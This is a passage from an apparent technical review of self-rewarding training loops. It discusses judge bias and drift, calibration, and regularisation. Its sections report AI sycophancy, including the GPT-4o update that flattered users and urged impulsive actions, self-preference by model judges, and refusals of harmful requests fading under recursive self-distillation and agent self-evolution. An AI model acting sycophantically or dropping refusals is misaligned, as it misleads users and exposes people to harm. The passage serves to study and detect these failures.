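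Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in the last two. They say position bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

| Stage | Length-adjusted win rate | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings | Agreement with human rankings, no meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 55.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
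| Round 1 | 27.9% | 60.1% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 61.6% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 64.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The judge's agreement with people fell in the first round, peaked in the second and ended almost exactly at the original model's level, while the win rate rose by more than 16 points. The agreement test used 580 human-ranked answers to 190 prompts, which gives each percentage a standard error of roughly two points, so some of the peak may be due to chance.

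Wu and colleagues suggest that the gain faded because the model's answers had become unlike the human-written answers in the test. That is plausible, but the judge may instead have got worse, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody ranked the model's own answers by hand. Instead, the team compared the judge's verdicts with GPT-4's on the best and worst of seven answers by the original model. Agreement rose to 64.5%, but it also reached 64.4% in the loop that never trained its judge.

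### Does a model favour its own answers?

Position bias is common even in judges that have not been through self-training. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models to compare pairs of news summaries, then swapped the order. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and a small Llama 2 model 89%. A developer can show every pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that flip, but with the Llama model that would leave only about one comparison in nine.

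They mainly studied self-preference, in which a model scores its own outputs above those of people or other models even though human raters consider them equally good. After averaging over both presentation orders, they found signs of it in all three models. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models that recognised it better also preferred it more strongly. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition contributes to the preference.

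Later studies disagree about how large the bias is. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that gets a question wrong may also judge answers to it badly, whichever model wrote them. They replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. Such votes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

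Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On AlpacaEval, with a majority vote of three other models as the standard, the remaining self-preference was close to zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The larger models chose their own inferior answers less often overall, but more of those choices were specific to their own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports self-preference in reasoning models on open-ended tasks.

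In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models compared pairs of answers that two outside models had scored almost equally. Several of the strongest models were good at telling better answers from worse ones but still clearly favoured their own. Having the models compare answers on one dimension of quality at a time reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

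The most recent experiment found self-preference in every model tested. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising US physicians to eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

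Removing the grading criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26, and revealing the authors' names slightly reduced it. The models were therefore probably responding to features of the answers, such as style or the kind of evidence cited, rather than to the names. Physicians haven't finished their review, so we don't yet know whether a model's own ranking or the outside rankings came closer to what doctors think.

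These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different things. Ansari and colleagues count any preference that a model shows in both its writing and its grading. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the mistakes a judge would make no matter who wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues' broader measure matters more for a self-rewarding loop, since training reinforces a mistaken verdict whatever caused it.

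Self-preference could bias such a loop even though every candidate answer is the model's own. An undeserved bonus would cancel out if every answer got the same one, but that is unlikely. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured text that was more predictable to them. If that holds among a model's own answers, the most typical answer gets the largest bonus, and training makes it more typical still and so even more familiar to a live judge. With a different model as judge, familiarity to the judge doesn't automatically grow with each update to the policy.

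The bias doesn't cancel out when the model compares its own answers with those written by humans or other models. A team that mixes human answers into its training data and lets the model grade everything could discard the human ones.

### Is the judge's confidence justified?

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it, whereas a policy's confidence should match how often its answers are right. When a judge is 80% confident that people will prefer one answer, they should do so in 80% of such cases. It should be less confident when people's preferences are divided. If six people in ten prefer the friendlier of two letters, a calibrated judge should be 60% confident that a randomly chosen person will prefer it.

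If a judge gives scores instead of probabilities, a developer first has to convert the score gaps into probabilities. They can do this by grouping past comparisons by score gap and recording how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer in each group. They have to redo the conversion when the judge changes, because a half-point gap may reflect a much stronger preference after score inflation has squeezed the scores together.

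The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ judgements into $K$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of judgements in bin $k$, $\mathrm{conf}_k$ is their average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}_k$ is the share that were right or, for a preference judge, that matched the human choice. Suppose people check 200 of a judge's comparisons, with these invented results:

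| Judge's confidence | Comparisons | Average confidence | Agreement with people | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 80–90% | 40 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 90–100% | 90 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.077 |

The judge's expected calibration error is about 0.11, and two-thirds of it comes from the top bin. This is a problem for a loop that trains only on pairs the judge is sure about, because 18 of the 90 comparisons it would use from that bin contradict the human choice.

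A judge can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to trust. This judge agrees with people on 72.5% of the comparisons, so its ECE would be zero if it reported exactly 72.5% confidence every time. To be useful, its confidence also needs discrimination, which means being higher when the judge is right than when it is wrong. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct judgements from wrong ones no better than chance.

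### Confidence over repeated rounds

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tracked calibration and discrimination separately over five rounds of self-training. In each round, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. The team tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model was overconfident, averaging 96% confidence and 57% accuracy. The team first corrected this with a temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and then measured drift from the corrected model.

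Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but after five rounds the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Among the 20% of answers it was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more mistakes in 120 questions. Average accuracy would not have shown this drop, which affects the answers that users and automatic filters are most likely to trust.

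Self-training doesn't have to make a model more confident. If a model $\pi$ trains on exact samples $y$ from its own distribution, the expected update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The standard procedure in this experiment departed from that ideal by training on each answer twice and leaving out the least likely tokens when sampling. When Sumit and colleagues removed both departures, the model's entropy on its own answers stayed flat, though they ran this version only once.

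Training on self-generated preferences has no such neutral point, because it raises some answers and lowers others. In the closest test here, the team trained the model on the half of its answers it was most confident about. Confidence then exceeded accuracy by 4.6 points, whereas after training on a random half it was 0.3 points below accuracy. The team ran this test only once as well, and presents it as a warning rather than a result.

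They also corrected the temperature in later rounds without new labels, by matching the model's average uncertainty to that of the calibrated starting model. This worked almost as well as refitting the temperature on correct answers. The method still needs labels at the start, and it assumes that the model should remain as uncertain as it was then. A single temperature also doesn't fix mistakes among the most confident answers. It could lower a preference judge's stated confidence without changing any of its verdicts.

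*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests two small models that revise their exam answers using their own feedback, without retraining. Expected calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers became less accurate. One fine-tuning run improved calibration in the weaker model and worsened it in the stronger one. The abstract recommends recalibrating in every round, but the detailed results favour recalibrating once at the end, so the paper is a poor guide to when to recalibrate.

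Other studies of prompting report mixed effects on calibration. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that calibration error fell as models corrected themselves. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that built on their earlier answers with models that answered the same question afresh each time. When GPT-5.2 built on its own answers, its expected calibration error reached 0.629 by the fifth turn, nearly double its starting value. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 0.327 to almost zero by the second fresh attempt, but stayed at about 0.33 when it built on its own answers. Seeing its previous answer seems to have prevented Gemini from improving as it did through repetition alone.

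Some of the overconfidence in a self-rewarding loop may come from the training method rather than a bad judge, and would remain even with perfect labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on whole answers produces overconfidence even when the rewards are correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training one model on the same data, and recommends ordinary fine-tuning over reinforcement learning and DPO when reliable confidence is essential. None of these experiments measured a judge's calibration against human preferences over repeated rounds of self-reward, which is the figure a developer would most want.

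### When the answers change and the judge doesn't

A frozen judge can become less reliable as training changes the outputs it compares. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 85% of ordinary pairs, but on only 50% of pairs in which one answer contains a confident paragraph of legal advice. If 5% of pairs contain such a paragraph at the start, overall agreement is about 83%. If training raises that share to 60%, agreement drops to 64%. Agreement measured on a test set collected before the first round would still be about 83%.

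Distribution drift is a change in the kind of output the judge has to assess. The early test set has few examples of the answers that later become common, and those answers tend to be the ones the judge overrates.

Answers also become harder to tell apart. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Yuan and colleagues' loop for four rounds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and had a fixed outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, score each round's winning and losing answers. The score gap shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also grew more alike, which suggests that the answers themselves were converging, not just that the self-judge was choosing winners more arbitrarily. As answers converge, the judge's errors account for more of the winner's lead.

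Wang and colleagues restored the contrast between winning and losing answers by taking the loser from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also used a temporary, further-trained model to supply better winners. Together, the changes raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 19.7% to 29.4%. A judge is probably more reliable when it compares a good answer with a clearly worse one, but such pairs provide little training for the close decisions that matter later.

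There is also evidence that the self-judge's verdicts can be close to arbitrary. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked whether the implicit judge in a DPO-trained model agreed with the same model's written grades. The two disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third, close to the 50% expected from random verdicts.

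This result comes from one seven-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might be more consistent. The disagreement also doesn't show which judge was wrong. Zhou and colleagues add a training penalty for inconsistency, but even if the model's two judges agreed, their judgments might not match people's.

### Three tests of the judge

When a judge re-grades a fixed anchor set of answers, any consistent change in the grades comes from the judge. If the average rises but the ranking stays the same, the judge is inflating grades, whereas a changed ranking means the judge now rewards different things. Showing the judge each pair in both orders also reveals any growth in position bias.

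Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a change in the judge between rounds criterion drift, and point out that its scores are then no longer on the same scale. Suppose the original judge gives the original answers an average score of 4.1 and the new judge gives them 4.7, roughly as happened to Wu and colleagues. If the new judge gives the latest answers 4.8, the average in the training log rises by 0.7 points, but 0.6 of that comes from the change in grading. Two rounds can be compared fairly only if the same version of the judge grades both sets of answers.

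A developer can also check the judge by having models from other families rank the current answers, mixed with answers from earlier rounds and other models. The judges shouldn't be told which model wrote each answer. Ansari and colleagues' measure works well for this. It is the average rank that outside judges give an answer minus the rank its own model gives it. If the difference grows over the rounds, the policy is increasingly writing answers that appeal mainly to its own judge.

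Ranks are safer than raw scores for checking whether a judge favors its own answers, because some judges score every answer strictly. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, which alone would suggest that it underrates its work, yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of competing ones.

An outside judge can share the self-judge's bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show how much this matters. Let $b$ be the amount by which the loop's judge overrates a model's answers, and let $\lambda$ be the share of that bias in the outside judge. Assuming that the outside judge's other errors average out,

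$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\big(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}\big)$$

in expectation. If training raises the overrating by 0.5 points and the outside judge shares 60% of it, the outside judge will report 0.3 points of improvement that didn't happen. Using a different model family doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play experiment in which judges from other families accepted the same wrong answers that the loop's judge had learned to accept.

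Length is a likely source of shared bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more model judges averages out their individual quirks but leaves any bias they share. Disagreement between judges is therefore more informative than agreement, because it identifies answers that a person should read, whereas agreement may mean only that the judges share a bias.

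An outside judge can produce worse results than self-judging. When Wu and colleagues used a much larger, separately trained reward model to choose the pairs of answers, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging. They suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

**Comparing the judge with people on a sample of the current policy's answers** is the only one of these tests that can detect both a judge that has changed and answers that the judge can no longer assess. It also provides the labels needed for an ECE table like the one above. The results are more useful when broken down by length, topic or style, because a judge can agree with people on most requests and fail badly on a growing minority.

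When a judge and a rater disagree, someone has to decide whether the judge made a mistake or the question was a matter of taste. For their survey of self-improvement research, Chen, Zhu and Zheng had a language-model assistant classify papers and a person independently classify 30 of them. The two agreed on about 80% of 900 decisions. A third reader, who didn't know which classifications came from the model, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174, which suggests that few of them were close calls.

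A third reader would probably be less decisive about two condolence letters, because questions about tone have less clear answers than questions about what a paper reports. But the method still shows whether an agreement rate of 80% reflects differences of opinion or a judge that is usually wrong when it disagrees with the raters. It won't help if the raters and the judge make the same mistake, for example if both score responses higher for saying the user is right.

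## Sycophancy and weakened refusals: drift the judge does not penalise

A judge can slightly favour answers that take the user's side even if it grades consistently from round to round, ignores the order of the answers and agrees with people on most requests. Training on its verdicts then encourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Refusals of harmful requests can also weaken if nothing in the reward protects them. In both cases, the model's behaviour changes but its scores still look good.

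### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour has to pay for cleaning my gutters, doesn't she?", and in fact she doesn't. Some of the model's answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Under the exact KL-penalised update, the average of $A$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

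When the differences between scores are small compared with $\beta$, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the change simplifies to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A,r)}{\beta} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the user, and $\Delta$ is how much higher the judge scores them on average. The covariance form holds for any trait that can be given a number, such as warmth or length. The result comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), whose $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.

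Suppose 10% of the answers agree, the judge gives each of them a bonus of 0.2 points, and $\beta = 1$. The approximation predicts a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the first round, and the exact figure is 1.95. If the latest model always becomes the next reference, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, each round.

| Round | Answers that agree with the mistake | Resulting rise in average score |
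|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.07 |
| 15 | 69% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.15 |

After 20 rounds, most of the answers endorse the user's mistake, but this has raised the average score by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. A developer could easily take that for a small improvement in quality. The judge in this example never changes, so re-grading an anchor set would show no drift. If the judge is live and its bonus grows by 10% each round, agreement reaches 73% by round 10 instead of 45%.

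For agreement with the user to grow, the judge must favour it among the answers the model actually produces. If the model always corrects the user, there are no agreeing answers for the judge to favour. Agreement can also grow when the judge doesn't value it directly, if the agreeing answers are warmer and the judge rewards warmth.

The average gap in scores can be misleading when training optimises strongly for the score, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 3.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 3 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 3.2, so the judge seems to prefer corrections. With $\beta = 1$ and agreement starting at 10%, one exact round leaves the share of agreeing answers almost unchanged, so a check at that point would miss the problem. But the charming answers become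 a larger share of the agreeing ones, and agreement reaches 21% after two rounds and 51% after three.

### Do people and models reward agreement?

Early evidence came from ordinary preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that matching a user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred in Anthropic's data. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one. During reinforcement learning, a model with 52 billion parameters became more likely to give biased feedback and to change its answers to suit the user, but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

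Shapira and colleagues tested reward models more directly. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each one, generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. But the team instructed a model to write each kind of answer, so the score gaps may differ from those among answers it would give without that instruction.

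Agreement is often the right response, which makes preference data hard to interpret. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right.

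Results for users who were wrong differed between the datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and their instructions seems to matter a great deal. A self-judge that has learned from human preferences could therefore either favour or penalise agreement with users who are wrong.

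Some evidence also suggests that preference training is not the main source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise in any stage after fine-tuning came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when one model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

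*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the conflict between studies to how they measure sycophancy. A count of how often a model changes its answer reflects both the influence of the user's claim and how firmly the model held its original answer, and later training mostly affects the second.

These results weaken the case against human raters, but they don't show that repeated self-reward is safe. If sycophancy is already common before the first round, the loop can amplify it. On one test that Yang and colleagues used, the fine-tuned models abandoned correct answers under user pressure 50% to 61% of the time. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is a half, so a slight preference for agreement would have its greatest effect there.

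Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or models could avoid human raters' bias, but this depends on the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading rubrics for a language-model judge, then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on its scores. After 1,000 steps, training with rubrics that emphasised these values led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with rubrics that played them down.

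That is a small effect, especially since the team chose values likely to cause it. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. For comparison, placing a matching user profile just before the question, without any training, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of sycophancy across successive rounds of self-reward, so the 20-round table above shows only what a slight bias could do. A developer could measure it fairly easily by asking the model the same set of questions with mistaken claims after every round and counting how often it accepts the claims. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for such questions matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. Moonshot's ban on opening compliments would catch open flattery but not an answer that accepts a false premise.

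Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the 20-round example it is exactly 0.2 points, which cancels the judge's bonus. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty needs a reliable way to detect inappropriate agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

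### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a developer missing sycophancy while its metrics looked good is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The case shows how a change in the reward can get past a developer's tests, but it is not evidence of how often self-rewarding loops fail, because it involved feedback from users rather than a model judging its own answers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

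The covariance formula shows how this can happen. When a reward is a weighted sum of two signals, its bias towards agreement is the same weighted sum of their biases. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 points lower than corrections, and user ratings score them 0.5 points higher. If the weights change from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the combined reward goes from scoring corrections 0.14 points higher to scoring agreement 0.02 points higher, and training starts to push the model towards agreement. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

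User ratings may be especially prone to this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share its mistakes. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up ratings do come from the users who wrote the prompts.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable metrics more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

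OpenAI later described this as the wrong call. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User approval was part of both the reward and the trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic. A self-rewarding loop has the same weakness if its outside judge also rewards agreement. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

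### Refusals that fade without a reward

A model's behaviour can also drift without any judge. Self-distillation trains a model to behave as it would if it could see some extra text, such as an instruction or feedback. The same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the extra text, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing it. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher. The standard therefore changes along with the model, as it does with a live judge, although self-distillation isn't preference training because nothing compares or scores the answers.

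Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang ran this procedure on Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026). They used 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They updated each model after every answer, so one pass through the prompts produced 20 successive teachers. They then tested each model on 440 different harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

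The table shows how often the models complied with those requests when the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers.

| Training prompts | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones | 72% | 90% |
| Only harmless prompts, selected to weaken refusals | 83% | 70% |
| Only harmless prompts, selected to preserve refusals | 28% | 55% |

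With harmful requests, this took six passes (about 120 updates) for Qwen3 and four (about 80) for Phi-4. When the student wrote the answers instead, the same cue produced only 47–57% compliance after 30 to 50 passes.

These figures come from the worst point in each run. The team chose the checkpoint that complied most on held-out questions, excluding those where the model had started to produce nonsense, as all the models eventually do. Among Qwen3 models, compliance rose more in larger models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while compliance in the 32-billion-parameter model rose by 64 percentage points.

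A more realistic version replaced the cue with messages from another language model simulating a user, which was told to be positive and accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. In the version where the simulated user responded to finished answers, it had to praise whatever the model wrote, so it also praised unsafe answers once they appeared.

Two controls suggest that recursion is the cause. Compliance didn't rise when the team kept the original model as the teacher throughout, or when they fine-tuned the models on the original teacher's 20 safe answers. With a cue not to help, compliance stayed about the same or fell, so the content of the cue also matters.

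It is less clear how a harmless cue has this effect. When the team first added the cues to prompts, the original models refused as often as before or more often. So, unlike in the gutter example, the drift isn't the steady growth of a bias that was visible at the start. The models changed most in the first few tokens of their answers, where a refusal usually begins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesise that the cue shifts those tokens slightly and that repeated training amplifies the shift.

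Ordinary tests would have missed the problem. The models' scores on school mathematics and on following precise instructions held up while their refusals disappeared.

The team tried one remedy, which was to train on the harmless prompts that their method predicted would do the least damage. It worked for Qwen3 but not for Phi-4, whose compliance doubled. This is odd because they also report that randomly chosen harmless prompts caused no misalignment in early trials. Either the selection method is unreliable for Phi-4 or those trials were too limited to show the effect.

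The frozen-teacher result resembles Shafayat and colleagues' finding that stored labels made self-training on mathematics much more stable. Together, these results are a good argument for freezing the judge in a self-rewarding loop, although the judge in the gutter example was also frozen and its constant bonus was still enough to make most of the answers sycophantic.

### Safety decline in self-evolving agents

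Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and some improve from experience by updating their weights, their memory or the way they organise their work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them less safe. One method studied was Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding tasks and solves them while a program checks the results. After training on self-generated data, every model tested had lower safety scores, even when the data contained nothing harmful.

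The decline under Absolute Zero was gradual over 200 steps. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a similar decline in three small models from different developers. The models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of Absolute Zero or another self-training method. They report that penalising changes to the small set of internal features behind refusals preserved safety better than adding a safety reward.

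Two of the experiments by Shao and colleagues changed no model weights. In the first, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model collected strategies from its past work. When given those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The share of successful attacks rose to 20.6%, so about a quarter of requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Telling the agent to treat these memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

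The second experiment is closer to self-reward. An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced a design in which the model writes three solutions and a selection step combines them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Nothing in the design rewarded harm itself, but the selection step tended to favour more detailed solutions, and more detailed malware is more harmful.

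Yuan and colleagues' five-point rubric could have the same effect, because it awards nothing for declining a dangerous request. A plain refusal would probably score one or two out of five, while a thorough answer to the same request could score four or five. If the training prompts included such requests, the loop could train the model to stop refusing them, even with a perfectly consistent judge.

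Other recent tests also find safety declining. *SEABench* (2026) counts 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by agents that had evolved, compared with 833 in as many attempts by agents that had not. The evolved agents also completed more of their tasks. The benchmark searches for situations that cause trouble, so these rates don't show how often agents fail in normal use. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports declining safety over up to 800 steps, even when agents learned only from harmless tasks.

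No failed replication appears to have been published, which is reassuring about the basic finding but less informative about its cause. Earlier research cited by Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so some of the decline in self-evolving agents may come from further training of any kind. A comparison with an equal amount of training on fixed data from outside the loop would settle this, but most of these experiments lack one.

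Adding examples of refusals to an agent's experience reduced unsafe behaviour in the 800-step experiments, but the agents then also refused harmless requests. A developer who tracks refusals of harmful requests therefore needs to track refusals of harmless ones too, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

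## Choosing regularisation, and what it can and cannot hold in place

Freezing the judge removes one source of drift, but the policy can still move towards whatever the frozen judge overrates. Developers therefore add regularisation, meaning any change to training that limits how far or in which direction the model moves. Some methods penalise distance from an earlier model. Others correct a known bias in the judge, discount verdicts that look unreliable, or change which answers go into the preference pairs. Most of these methods make training steadier, but there is much less evidence that they keep it anchored to human intent, because the teams that test them rarely compare the judge's verdicts with people's on the current policy's answers.

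### The reference model matters as much as the penalty

When a loop replaces its reference model every round, the KL penalty applies only to the latest step. Suppose the reward stays the same and each round reaches the exact solution. Then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta} = \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/T}\right)$$

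So $T$ rounds at $\beta$ give exactly the same result as one round at $\beta/T$, and doubling both $\beta$ and the number of rounds leaves the result unchanged. A per-round penalty therefore slows drift but does not limit how much accumulates over many rounds.

Measuring the divergence one round at a time is misleading for the same reason. In the earlier 20-round example, where the judge slightly favoured answers that endorsed a user's mistake, each model's KL divergence from the previous one never exceeds about 0.005, and all 20 add up to less than 0.08, but the last model's divergence from the starting model is 1.58. KL divergences between successive models don't add up to the overall divergence, so a developer should always log the divergence from the starting model.

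Keeping the starting model as the reference does limit the total. With $\beta = 1$, the share of answers endorsing the mistake would stop at 12% instead of reaching 86%, however many rounds followed. There is a limit even if the judge is live. The constant $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so if the judge's scale has a range of $R$ points, the exact solution always satisfies

$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}$$

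When answers are scored from 0 to 5, no answer can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start if $\beta = 5$, or 148 times if $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is $e^{50}$ times, which is too high to have any practical effect.

A developer can choose $\beta$ based on the judge's likely mistakes. Suppose the judge sometimes overrates an answer by a full point, and the developer is willing to let that mistake raise the answer's odds by at most 50%. That requires $e^{1/\beta} \le 1.5$, or a $\beta$ of at least about 2.5. With a fixed reference, this limits real improvement just as strictly, so an answer that really is one point better also gains only 50% in odds.

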